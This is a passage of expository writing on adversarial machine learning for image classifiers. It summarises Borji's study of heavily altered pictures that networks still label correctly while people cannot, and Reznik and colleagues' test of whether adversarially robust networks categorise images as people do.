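A network can also be too insensitive to a change. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies pictures altered so heavily that people can't recognise them but the network still gives the original label. For a picture x with correct label y, the altered picture x′ must satisfy

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

The method reverses the usual projected gradient descent attack. It repeatedly moves the picture down the gradient of the loss for y, which keeps the network confident in that label. If the picture comes within ε of the original, the attack moves it back out to that distance.

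The network still assigns these pictures their original labels, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. The most heavily altered ones resemble fooling images, although each started from a real picture. Their labels are correct only for the original pictures.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept the original label for every picture at nearly 100% confidence, with perturbations up to an L2 length of 16, or about 74 grey levels per value. Borji mainly used other classifiers as stand-ins for people, including VGG-11, which was trained separately and played no part in the attack. As a control, Borji drew Gaussian noise for each picture, scaled it to the same L2 length as the attack's perturbation, and clipped the result to the valid range.

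Five people then labelled pictures of both kinds, with the option of answering "cannot tell". The table shows the share of pictures labelled correctly.

| Minimum L2 length | VGG-11, attack | VGG-11, noise | People, attack | People, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

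VGG-11 recognised far more of the attacked pictures than of the noisy ones, so the attack preserved information that a second network could use. The accuracy of another stand-in, trained only on outlines, fell from 60% to 10.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The pilot collected too few human answers to support more than a broad conclusion. The 8% at the largest size is one correct answer out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 25%. At a length of 5, the interval for attacked pictures is 42% to 84%, which includes the 50% for noise. The pilot supports the claim that people fail to recognize pictures the network still labels with near certainty, but it can't establish whether attacked pictures are easier or harder for people to recognize than pictures with random noise of the same length.

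Other networks are also imperfect stand-ins for people. A second network may fail on a picture that a person could recognise, because the perturbation is specific to the first network. Borji therefore added CLIP, which compares pictures with captions. With perturbations of length 8 on CIFAR-10, CLIP recognised 66% of attacked pictures and 17% of noisy ones. On pictures from ten ImageNet classes, the largest perturbations reversed the order, and CLIP recognised 33% of attacked pictures and 61% of noisy ones. Clipping shortens the noise, which might explain part of this reversal but not the CIFAR-10 result. The effect is much weaker on MNIST, where a second network still recognised 94% of the most heavily altered digits.

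An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary small perturbations still gave every heavily altered picture its original label. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of these pictures. A detector that measured how far the network's inner activations were from those of ordinary pictures flagged all of them until Borji added this distance to the attack's loss. Detection then fell to zero, and the attack succeeded almost as often as before.

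### Do robust networks agree with people?

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training makes images that match a network's inner activations easier for people to recognise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training also makes networks sort pictures into the same classes as people do. They used four ImageNet networks that kept 42% to 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4 grey levels.

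For each pair of networks, they searched for pictures on which the two disagreed confidently. To avoid static, they searched over the inputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet instead of over individual pixels. If one network should see class A and the other class B, the search minimises

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' confidences. This produced 1,008 pictures with object-like shapes. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

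The networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made to target them. The design fixes the average at about 50%, because every choice agrees with one network in the pair and disagrees with the other, so the informative comparison is between networks, and none did clearly better than the rest. The pictures weren't simply ambiguous, since the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose confidences matched people's choices would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

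Seventeen other robust networks had no part in making the pictures, so they provide a test without this constraint. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Adversarial training requires a network's label to stay the same only when a photograph is altered slightly, and these pictures are not slight alterations of photographs.
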